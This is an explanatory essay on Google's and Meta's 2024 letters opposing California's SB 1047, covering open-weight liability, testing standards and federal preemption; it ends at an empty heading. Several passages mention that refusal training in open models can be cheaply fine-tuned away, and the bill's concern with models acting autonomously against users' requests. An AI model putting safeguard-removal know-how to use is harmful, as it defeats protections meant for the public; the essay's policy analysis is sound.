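# Google and Meta's 2024 letters opposing California's SB 1047

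## SB 1047 and the circumstances of the two letters

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required companies that train the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and put safeguards in place before release. The state attorney general would have enforced both requirements. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

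Three advocacy organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they backed it from outside the legislature: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a nonprofit that organises young people around the harms of AI. Their reasons for supporting it differed. In a Senate analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the Center for AI Safety cites warnings that the next generation of models might be able to cause catastrophes. In the same analysis, Economic Security California Action complains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control the cloud computing and large models that smaller firms depend on.

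In the middle of that year Meta and Google each wrote to legislators to object. Both companies train very large models. Meta also gives its Llama models away as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. (The letters and most press reports call this "open source".)

### Who wrote, when and to whom

Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president and deputy chief privacy officer, wrote the company's five-page letter to Wiener. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that he sent it on a Tuesday, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, a CalMatters report from August 2024, places it in June. The most likely date is 25 June, the last Tuesday of the month, because Meta is not on the list of organisations with registered positions published by an Assembly committee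 that heard the bill on 18 June. This evidence is circumstantial, since a letter to a bill's author need not appear on a committee's list. If that date is right, Sherman sent the letter a week before the bill's next hearing, on 2 July, which is transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

Organisations writing to the California legislature usually state a formal position, such as "oppose" or "oppose unless amended". In the passages that reporters quoted from his letter, Sherman expressed "significant concerns" and said that Meta shared Wiener's aim of safe and responsible development, but he used neither phrase. It is therefore unclear whether Meta was offering to drop its objections if the bill were amended.

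Less is known about Google's letter. The Markup quotes it as one of several "lengthy letters" that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent to lawmakers, but gives no signatory, date or named recipient. The article appeared in the days before the Assembly Appropriations Committee decided the bill's fate in mid-August, so Google must have written before the amendments of 19 August. Only the quoted passages of both letters are available.

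### The text they were objecting to

Wiener's bill changed so often that an objection to it has to be read against the draft it addressed. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) records ten rounds of amendment between 20 March and 22 August. The draft in print on 25 June dated from 20 June and included changes that the Assembly's privacy committee had proposed on 18 June.

The largest of those changes removed the "limited duty exemption". Under the earlier draft, a developer could exempt a planned model from the bill's later requirements by certifying before training began that it would not have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce calling this a catch-22, because a developer has to train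 a model in order to test it but could not train it until it had established that the model was exempt. The Chamber overstated the problem, because the draft let a developer train without the exemption if it took on the full set of duties. But the committee agreed that asking for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist was confusing. It also saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill whose premise was that all models above a certain size are risky. It therefore removed the exemption and applied the full set of duties to every model large enough to be covered, which made the bill simpler but also stricter for some developers.

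If Google wrote after 3 July, it was responding to a slightly later draft. That draft changed the auditing requirement and gave the state's Labor Commissioner a role in enforcement, but kept developers' main duties.

### Which models and which harms

The bill's duties applied to "covered models". In June 2024, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model was also covered if someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The cost condition had entered the text on 5 June. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the computing needed to qualify.

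From 2027 a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed the computing thresholds by regulation, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", and it listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
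- the same scale of harm from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that a model gave out did not count if the information was publicly accessible anyway.

A developer's responsibilities extended beyond the original model to "covered model derivatives". These were unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies modified too little to count as new covered models. One of the main disputes over the bill was who should be responsible for derivatives that other people controlled.

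### What a developer had to do

The developer had to meet most of the requirements before training the model. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and write a safety and security protocol. Following the protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The text in CalMatters leaves that standard largely undefined, except that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The protocol also had to name specific tests, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and explain how the testing accounted for later modification of the model. Senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to send the Frontier Model Division a copy of the protocol, and any revised version within ten business days.

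Before using the trained model or making it available to others, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm. The developer then had to put reasonable safeguards in place and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the model's actions could be traced back to it. Developers could not use a covered model commercially or publicly, or release it or a derivative, if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable a critical harm.

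From before training onwards, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model, and all derivatives the developer controlled. The limit to derivatives the developer controlled was new. The previous draft had covered copies on machines in the custody of the developer or a computing-cluster operator, with an exception for certain licences that CalChamber found hard to interpret. The committee read the new wording to mean that downloaded open-weight models would not need a built-in kill switch.

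Other duties continued while the model was in use. A developer had to report a safety incident to the Frontier Model Division within 72 hours of learning of it or having enough facts to reasonably believe that it had happened. Incidents included the theft of a model's parameters, a critical failure of its controls, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The developer also had to certify its compliance, under penalty of perjury, within 30 days of first release and every year after that. From January 2028 it would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

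The bill also set rules for operators of large computing clusters. They would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, find out whether the customer meant to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's resources. They would also have had to publish uniform prices. Google, as a major cloud provider, would have faced these rules as well as the duties on developers.

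### Enforcement

The attorney general could sue, and a court could award damages, order a full shutdown, or grant an injunction, which could require the developer to delete the model. Injunctions were available only after death, injury, theft or damage to property, or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.

The bill put no such condition on civil penalties, so a developer could be fined for a missing or inadequate protocol before anyone came to harm. The bill's text capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the penalty for any later violation at 30 percent. For a model just above the threshold, those caps are about $10 million and $30 million. The committee's analysis instead describes the base as the cost of developing the model excluding labour, which could be a larger sum. No civil penalty could apply to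 a violation before 2026.

The bill also protected employees who reported violations, and it provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant for research and for smaller firms.

### Opposition before the letters

Industry had been fighting the bill for three months by then, mostly through its associations. On 26 March CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, led a coalition letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The signatories said they shared the goal of safe AI but that the federal government was already dealing with it. The Senate Judiciary Committee prepared *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) for the hearing a week later, on 2 April. SIIA (2024), the Software and Information Industry Association, published a second coalition letter, which went to the Senate Appropriations Committee on 8 May and opened in much the same way. Its signatories still objected to a "positive safety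 determination", a term Wiener had already replaced with the limited duty exemption.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wrote separately in April. Its policy director, O'Boyle (2024), welcomed CalCompute but opposed the rest of the bill. The group also argued that the bill's lighter treatment of models built on existing ones would entrench the largest developers, a very different concern from those Meta later raised.

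The April analysis in CalMatters lists nine organisations against the bill. By 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had counted nineteen opposed outright and two opposed unless amended. TechNet, a technology trade association whose members included Google and Meta, was on both lists. Neither company was listed under its own name.

Most of the objections were familiar by the time Meta wrote. The coalition had already complained about conflict with federal rules, technically infeasible requirements, and developers' liability for what other people did with their models. Now individual companies were making such arguments under their own names. The Washington Examiner called Sherman's letter the first time that Meta had publicly undermined AI regulation at the state level, but the article offers no history of Meta's earlier lobbying to support this. Wiener responded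 with a statement the same day.

*Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges* (Lacourt, 2024) quotes Sherman's one-sentence summary of Meta's case, which was that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger the open models that startups and small businesses rely on, depend on standards that "do not exist", and fragment regulation. In its letter, quoted by The Markup, Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Neither company said much about the bill's whistleblower protections.

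## Responsibility for what others do with open models

Meta mainly objected that SB 1047 would hold it responsible for what other people did with its models. GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle report, quotes Sherman's objection to "disproportionate obligations on model developers". The Washington Examiner quotes him on "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". According to The Markup, he also argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models like Llama. The article quotes nothing about open models from Google's letter.

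The argument depends on how little control a developer keeps after publishing a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a user or repair a weak safeguard. It can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), doing this to the leading open models of the time required under $2.50 and 45 minutes of work.

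*A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a July 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, explains how the bill could end open releases. If a developer has to vouch for modified versions and cannot prevent dangerous modifications, the only sure way to comply may be to keep the weights private. The law might be read more mildly, but corporate lawyers tend to advise caution when one possible reading carries millions of dollars in liability. Startups that cannot afford to train large models would then lose the best ones they could build on.

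None of this applied to the models Meta had already released, so the dispute was about the next generation. Meta's largest model, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, came out in July 2024 and took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold.

### How the bill reached modified copies

Wiener changed the rule on modified models several times. Under the 16 May draft, according to Brookings, someone could alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it. The 5 June draft set a limit by no longer counting a model as a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing used to train the original. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then replaced that percentage with a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 operations.

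For a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, the old limit of 25 percent was about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, close to the new limit of 3 × 10^25. For a model trained with ten times as many operations, the old limit would have been 2.5 × 10^26, while the new one stayed at 3 × 10^25. The change therefore helped the developers of the largest models, because responsibility passed to someone else sooner.

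If Meta had released a covered model under the June text, the rule would have worked like this:

1. Meta is the developer, because it did the initial training.
2. Someone downloads the model. They may leave it unchanged, connect it to other software, strip out its safeguards, or fine-tune it with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. In each case the result is a covered model derivative.
3. That person is not a "developer" under the bill and has none of a developer's duties. Meta keeps its duties for the original model, and some of them extend to the derivative.
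4. If the person's fine-tuning reaches 3 × 10^25 operations, the result is a new covered model and they become its developer.

Some of Meta's duties would have extended only to derivatives that it controlled. These included protecting the model against theft and misuse, reporting safety incidents, and being able to carry out a full shutdown. But Meta's tests and safeguards would have had to address derivatives no matter who controlled them, and the bill would have barred Meta from releasing the original model if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk.

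Meta was therefore right that the bill held it partly responsible for copies it could no longer control. But the bill did not make developers automatically liable whenever someone misused their model. The attorney general would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties, most of which required only what was reasonable. A coalition letter of 23 August, published by the computer and communications trade association CCIA (2024), wrongly claimed that developers would be "liable for any potential harm" caused by models built on theirs.

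### Thirty percent of the threshold

The limit of 3 × 10^25 operations was 30 percent of the computing that brought a model under the bill. The committee's analysis expressed doubt that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of modifications, using GPT-4 as an example.

According to leaked specifications, which the committee thought roughly right, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of the original training data.

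The computing needed to train a given model grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so thirty percent of GPT-4's training would be about 3.9 trillion tokens. That is nearly 20 million times the amount at which its behaviour begins to change. The committee considered whether a developer could guarantee safety up to that limit and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible."

The example shows how large the gap was, but changing a model's behaviour is different from giving it a new dangerous ability. A small amount of fine-tuning can stop a model refusing requests, while teaching it difficult science it has not already learned is likely to take much more.

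A developer can assess the risk from inexpensive modifications before release by removing the safeguards from its own model and testing what the model can then do. The bill required developers to explain how their testing assessed the risks of modification, and the 5 June draft had mentioned outside experts modifying a model to demonstrate dangerous abilities. If the model cannot help anyone cause a critical harm even without its safeguards, how easily they can be removed matters much less.

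It is harder to predict what someone might add with a large amount of further training, but few people could afford to train near the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. Understanding AI estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million at the time, so reaching the limit would have cost around $30 million. The committee's doubt is most serious for projects between these extremes, such as a well-funded group spending a million dollars to train a model on specialist biological data. The original developer would have remained responsible for the result without knowing what the data would be.

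Mozilla (2024) raised the same problem in a letter to Wiener on 8 August, which the AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face also signed. They doubted that a developer acting in good faith could identify tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives. They compared the duty to asking the maker of a word processor to ensure that nobody used it to write a ransom note. The comparison exaggerates the bill's scope, since a ransom note falls far short of a critical harm. But the signatories also argued that developers could not control what users did without invading their privacy, and that objection applies however serious the harm is.

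The committee's solution was to let the Frontier Model Division revise the fine-tuning limit starting in 2027. A lower limit would have relieved Meta of responsibility after less fine-tuning, but it would also have made smaller companies that fine-tuned Meta's models subject to all of a developer's duties. This trade-off remained in August, when the legislature set the limit at $10 million spent on fine-tuning.

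### Who should answer for misuse

Wiener replied on the day of Meta's letter. "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing," he said in a statement quoted by the Washington Examiner. Both claims were accurate about the bill's direct effect, at least for startups not spending on the order of $100 million to train a model. But Meta had argued that the bill would deter companies from releasing open models, which a law can do without banning them.

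Wiener gave a fuller answer that summer in an interview with Piper (2024), a Vox journalist, who asked about the fear that Meta would stop releasing Llama. He said that he had amended the bill in response to open-source developers, and that if someone made "more than minimal changes" or significant ones, the result would at some point become a new model and the original developer would no longer be liable. This made it sound as if the original developer's liability would end much sooner than it would have under the June text, which required fine-tuning that would have cost around $30 million.

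Wiener also argued that developers were already liable, because anyone harmed by a carelessly released model can sue the company for negligence under existing law. Only the attorney general could have sued under SB 1047. Nathan Calvin, senior counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, made a similar point to Rodriguez on The 80,000 Hours Podcast in August. He thought that software companies had wrongly generalised from Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

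This reply does not fully answer Meta's objection, because the bill added to existing law. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, which is difficult when a criminal has modified and used the model. The June draft would have allowed the state to fine a developer for an inadequate safety protocol before any harm occurred, and prohibited some releases outright.

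Calvin also answered Meta directly. He told the Chronicle, in a report that GovTech reprinted, that a company ought to answer for the results if it exposes people to a danger that grave "without good justification". Sunny Gandhi, vice president of government affairs at Encode Justice, spoke more generally about technology companies, telling The Markup that the bill held them to the same standards as "pretty much all other products".

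Gandhi's comparison was loose. Wiener told Piper that most product liability is strict, meaning a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless, and that he had rejected strict liability for this bill. SB 1047 was more lenient than product law in that respect, but stricter in imposing detailed duties before anyone was harmed.

Both sides also compared AI models to cars. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, said in the GovTech report that the maker is liable when a defective car injures someone, and that the same should apply to technology. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the bill was like making car manufacturers pay for any crash by a driver who had altered the vehicle.

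Banafa's version suits a model that fails on its own, but it leaves out the modification that worried Meta. Midha included the modification but exaggerated the liability, since the bill covered only catastrophes and unreasonable risks. He also didn't address whether the manufacturer should have expected the modification. A closer comparison would be a car whose main safety system any owner could remove in under an hour for a few dollars, with mass casualties as a possible result. Whether the manufacturer should sell that car depends on how likely the disaster is and how useful the car is otherwise.

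Understanding AI made a similar point about trucks, which people can fill with fertiliser and diesel fuel to make bombs. Truck manufacturers could not certify that this would never happen, and banning trucks for that reason would be absurd. Similarly, a model that helps someone carry out a $500 million cyberattack might also help many others find and fix weaknesses in their systems. The article said it was hard to predict whether a court would let Meta defend a release by citing such benefits. The word "unreasonable" and Calvin's phrase "without good justification" both suggest that it might, but the bill did not specify this.

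Some supporters accepted that the bill might stop certain releases and thought it should. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people once its safeguards were gone, and anyone could remove them, then publishing the weights would amount to publishing the dangerous version. This argument is strong for a model with that ability but weaker for one whose danger is uncertain, because a cautious company might withhold that one too. The two sides disagreed partly because they expected different levels of danger from the next generation of models.

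### Shutting down a model that others hold

Opponents also claimed that the bill would require a "kill switch" in open models. This claim does not appear in the quoted passages of Meta's letter, but other opponents made it repeatedly. They included Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, and Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, in her letter to Wiener of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

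Wiener replied four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that a developer had to be able to shut down a model only while the developer possessed it. He considered the bill clear on this point. Calvin told Rodriguez that Li's claim was false.

Brookings found the wording less clear. The June definition of a full shutdown covered "a covered model" and, separately, all derivatives "controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy on a stranger's computer counted as a derivative, but the second part excluded it because the developer did not control it. However, the copy was arguably still "a covered model", and the first part did not require developer control. The committee plainly meant to exclude downloaded copies, and the August amendments added the missing words about control. Li and Lofgren therefore misjudged the provision's purpose, but they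 had some grounds for concern in the text.

Settling this point left Meta's main objection unanswered, because a developer that could not recall a model still had to decide before releasing it whether modified copies would pose an unreasonable risk.

### What startups stood to lose

Small companies worried about direct liability as well as losing access to open models. Carlos Gaitan, chief executive of the weather-forecasting company Benchmark Labs, feared that his models would grow large enough for the bill to cover. He said in the GovTech report that he would then be liable if an arsonist used one of his forecasts to set a fire. This was very unlikely, because his company would have had to train a model at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and the fire would have had to amount to a critical harm that the company had unreasonably risked.

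An indirect effect on startups was more plausible. Sherman wrote that the bill "discourages a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete", and opponents quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* feared that Meta would close its models to reduce its liability. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said that open-weight models let "more small players" bring ideas to market, though she did not comment on the bill in the remarks that Understanding AI quotes. Wiener's assurance that the bill did not cover startups did not address this concern, because they could still lose a supplier that it did cover.

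Startups' losses would have depended on the price of computing. As computing became cheaper, Meta could have trained and released better models without spending more than $100 million. Understanding AI thought companies might never need to spend more than that, in which case the bill would have had little effect on anyone. But it thought it more likely that the best models would cost more than $100 million and stay closed, while the open ones fell well behind.

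The June text therefore supports a limited version of Meta's argument. It gave companies a reason to hesitate before publishing the weights of their largest future models, and that hesitation could have hurt startups. It did not prohibit open release, regulate the startups that used open models, or make developers liable for every misuse. Nobody could show in 2024 how many releases it would have prevented, and Meta had an interest in predicting many.

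### Meta's position in 2026

Two years later Meta was still arguing against restrictions on open weights. It signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026), an industry letter dated 24 July 2026. Mozilla, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which had all criticised SB 1047, also signed. Google is not among the 25 signatories on NVIDIA's copy. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised the letter and that it had 235 signatories by early August. He reads it as an attempt to dissuade the US government from banning or limiting open models on safety grounds.

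Much of the letter repeats arguments that opponents of SB 1047 had made. Its signatories argue that open models let startups and universities build on advanced systems without training their own, increase competition, and free customers from depending on a single supplier. They add that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that would stay hidden in a closed one.

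The 2026 signatories also concede that developers cannot control model weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". This fact was central to the dispute over derivatives. In 2024 Meta had argued that developers should not have to answer for what others did with their models. The signatories call the loss of control a real risk, but say that the government should not respond by prohibiting open weights. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and do not say who should be responsible if a modified model causes a catastrophe.

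Anthropic, a developer of closed models, did not sign. Three days later, according to Willison, it published its own position, warning that people could misuse models for cyber or biological attacks but saying it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

Signing the letter did not commit Meta to releasing any model openly. The letter shows that the company still defended open release as a policy, but not whether it still gave away its most capable models. If Meta has kept some of them closed since the veto, SB 1047 cannot be the only reason, because it never became law.

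## Testing standards, federal rules and the cost to California

Meta's remaining objections applied to closed models as much as open ones. Sherman argued that nobody knew how to carry out the tests the bill required, that California was the wrong government to require them, and that the state's AI industry would suffer.

### Standards that "don't exist"

The Washington Examiner quotes Sherman's complaint that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing it contemplated, and that industry and governments were still deciding which benchmarks and testing frameworks to use. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models.)

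The word "mandate" fit an earlier draft of the bill better than the version that was probably current when he wrote. On 5 June the bill still required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which meant industry best practice and relevant guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and from the Frontier Model Division, which did not yet exist and so had issued none. Later in June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed that duty, so developers only had to "consider" applicable guidance.

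Even after that change, the developer's safety protocol had to identify "specific tests and test results" that would give reasonable assurance about the model and its derivatives. The developer would choose the tests and decide what result was good enough, and the attorney general could later argue in court that it had chosen badly. Without a published standard to meet, a company could test a model at length and still not know whether it had done enough.

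The June draft offered courts some help by asking the Division to propose jury instructions that compared a developer's protocol with those of similar developers. The California Legislature's revised text of 3 July, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced this comparison with more general wording about the protocol's rigour and quality.

In her letter from the House Science Committee, Representative Lofgren made the same objection as Meta. She called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy" and said developers lacked the standardised evaluations needed to establish with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm. She also said the bill required firms to "adhere to" voluntary guidance, but it no longer did.

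Wiener answered her in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He pointed to a new NIST draft on the misuse of AI models and to the safety commitments companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May. He argued that legislators would never legislate if they waited for completely clear standards.

### What the two documents specified

NIST published its draft on 26 July, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). That was about a month after Meta's letter, so Sherman could not have taken it into account. The draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), came from the agency's US AI Safety Institute and was voluntary. It recommended roughly this procedure:

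1. List the ways in which someone might misuse the model, such as a particular kind of attacker using it to help make a biological weapon.
2. Decide how much risk of each kind is unacceptable, taking the model's benefits into account.
3. Measure the relevant abilities, using safer substitute tasks where a direct test would be dangerous. Cheap tests can come first, with more precise ones to follow if the results are worrying or inconclusive.
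4. Have independent experts try to get past the safeguards, and allow for any advantage in time or skill that real attackers would have.
5. Release the model only if the remaining risk is below the limit chosen in step 2.

NIST's testing method set no pass mark and left each developer to decide how much risk was acceptable. NIST also admitted that techniques for evaluating safeguards were "nascent" and that the link between a measured ability and actual harm was often unclear. For example, a model that did well on a simple benchmark might prove much less dangerous in a realistic test. SIIA, the trade association that had opposed the bill in May, later asked NIST to label its practices "aspirational" wherever it could not offer technical guidance.

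The Seoul commitments, made by sixteen organisations including Google and Meta, were less detailed. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, assess whether their models have reached it, and withhold a model if they cannot reduce the risk. The text prescribes no common tests, and each company was to set its own thresholds and publish them in a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

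A developer that followed both documents would have done much of what the bill required, but not all of it:

| SB 1047, June and July 2024 | NIST draft | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Name tests and results that give reasonable assurance | Method for testing; developer sets the limit | Developer sets and explains the limit |
| Describe tests so that outsiders can repeat them | Document methods in enough detail to reproduce | Be transparent, except where this adds risk or reveals sensitive commercial information |
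| Assess the risks of modified copies | Test what an attacker with the weights could do | No specific method |
| Guard against critical harm from autonomous behaviour | Outside the draft's scope | Any severe risk, with no list |
| Certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The omission of autonomous behaviour mattered because one of the bill's four critical harms was a model committing the equivalent of a serious crime on its own. *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomed the draft but said that accidents and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) still needed their own guidance. Following NIST's advice would not have proved compliance with the bill, though it would presumably have helped a developer argue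 in court that it had acted reasonably.

Sherman was therefore right about the state of the work, including the lack of an agreed standard. The British government's announcement from Seoul, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, reports that countries had only just agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

His claim about testing was weaker, because companies were already testing for such dangers without an agreed standard. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in September calling it "feasible and appropriate" to test whether the most powerful models can cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Google was also better prepared than Meta. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists three companies that had published detailed safety policies before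 the Seoul summit: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Wiener exaggerated when he said that waiting would mean never legislating. In its March letter, CalChamber had proposed waiting until the US AI Safety Institute finished its work, then considering rules tied to the institute's standards. But that could have taken a long time. The institute's second draft, announced in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, was still voluntary and was open for comment until 15 March 2025, almost a year after CalChamber's letter.

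The legislature could have avoided the uncertainty by writing specific tests into the law. Wiener rejected this as too rigid for such a new technology, since the tests might soon have become obsolete. Sherman had identified a real drawback of leaving them out, but a more precise law would have had drawbacks for Meta too.

### One state or the whole country

Sherman also warned that the bill would "introduce regulatory fragmentation", in the sentence that Lacourt quotes. The published extracts do not include his reasoning, but the usual argument is that a developer trains one model and offers it across the country, so if every state set its own size thresholds, tests and reporting deadlines, the developer would have to satisfy all of them. The strictest state would then in effect make the rules for everyone else.

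These dangers strengthen the argument for federal rules because a pandemic or a failure of the banking system would spread beyond California. Federal agencies also have knowledge that a state office might lack. NIST noted that information about chemical and biological weapons "may be closely guarded", which makes it hard even for developers to judge some risks.

The bill could have made rules either more or less consistent. It directed developers towards NIST's guidance and required the Frontier Model Division to reflect widely accepted national and international standards when it revised the thresholds. However, the Division could also issue its own standards, including more specific requirements under developers' existing duties. Large companies already faced differing rules abroad. According to the Assembly committee, the European Union's comparable threshold was 10^25 operations, a tenth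 of California's.

Wiener mainly replied that California had no federal law to conflict with. He told Lofgren that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". It had not legislated on data privacy or net neutrality, while California had acted on both. The floppy disk line is an exaggeration, as Lofgren's letter mentions the National AI Initiative Act, which her committee helped write and which led NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks. But companies could ignore that framework, and Wiener was right that Congress had set no binding safety rules for large models.

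President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, but an order is easier to undo than a statute. The Markup reports that Wiener cited the Republican Party's July 2024 promise to repeal Biden's order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Four academics supported Wiener on this point in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are computer scientists who won the Turing Award, Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. They said they would prefer federal rules "in a perfect world", but that Congress was gridlocked and the Supreme Court had just weakened federal agencies by ending Chevron deference, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

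Meta and Google had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, which included testing their models before release. Wiener argued that the bill mostly required developers to do what they had repeatedly promised. If so, the tests themselves should have added little to the companies' costs.

A company that only promises to test can later change how it tests or stop testing, while the bill would have added fines, audits and certification under penalty of perjury. Wiener wanted enforceable rules because, as The Markup quotes him telling legislative hearings, "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years" or what profit pressures they will face.

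The risk of differing state laws was a reasonable argument for a federal law, but Congress was not close to passing one in 2024. Rejecting the state bill would have meant continuing to rely on voluntary promises.

The same dispute arose again in 2025, when H.R. 1, a bill in Congress, proposed a ten-year pause on enforcing state AI laws. California House Democrats objected that the pause would expose Americans to harm, "especially without federal alternatives". California passed a narrower AI safety law, SB 53, later that year.

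### Whether companies would leave

Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI. Meta said the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" when the state should be encouraging it. In the passages The Markup quotes, neither company gives evidence for its prediction, estimates what compliance would cost, or names a project it would cancel or move.

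Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. As evidence, she cited Meta's recent decision not to release advanced multimodal models (models that handle images or sound as well as text) in Europe. She blamed Europe's "precautionary rules" for the decision, which Meta made in July, after writing to Wiener.

The example shows that Meta was willing to withhold a product from a very large market, but not that it would move its engineers. It is also unusual evidence, because Meta could make its prediction come true by withholding models from California too.

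Wiener replied that moving would achieve nothing, because the duties depended on doing business in California. The July text supports him in that it defined a developer by the model it trained, without mentioning where the company was based. A developer in Texas would have had the same duties as one in San Francisco, and could have escaped them only by giving up business in California, then the world's fifth-largest economy. Bengio and his co-signatories thought it "absurd" to expect large companies to do that.

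The point that developers could not avoid California's rules by moving is a good answer to the claim that they would relocate. It is a less complete answer to Google, which had also mentioned deployment, because a company could keep its offices in California and still delay a particular model there. It also makes Meta's complaint about fragmentation more serious, because it means California would be regulating models built and used mostly in other places.

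Wiener also replied that technology companies had opposed California's 2018 privacy law and "told us that everyone was going to leave", as he put it at an event held by the startup investor Y Combinator in July. The predicted departure did not happen. This is a reason to doubt confident predictions of an exodus, but it is little evidence about less visible effects, such as cancelled projects. A privacy law also differs from a law that could stop a company from releasing its main product.

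Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June that existing models fell below the threshold, so any immediate effect would have been small. The cost to California depended on how many future models crossed the threshold and how much work each one required. The quoted parts of the two letters cover neither point.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models were already Chinese, according to a ranking he had helped devise. Newsom vetoed the bill, but by 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese anyway. This might have happened sooner if he had signed it.

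### The researchers' case

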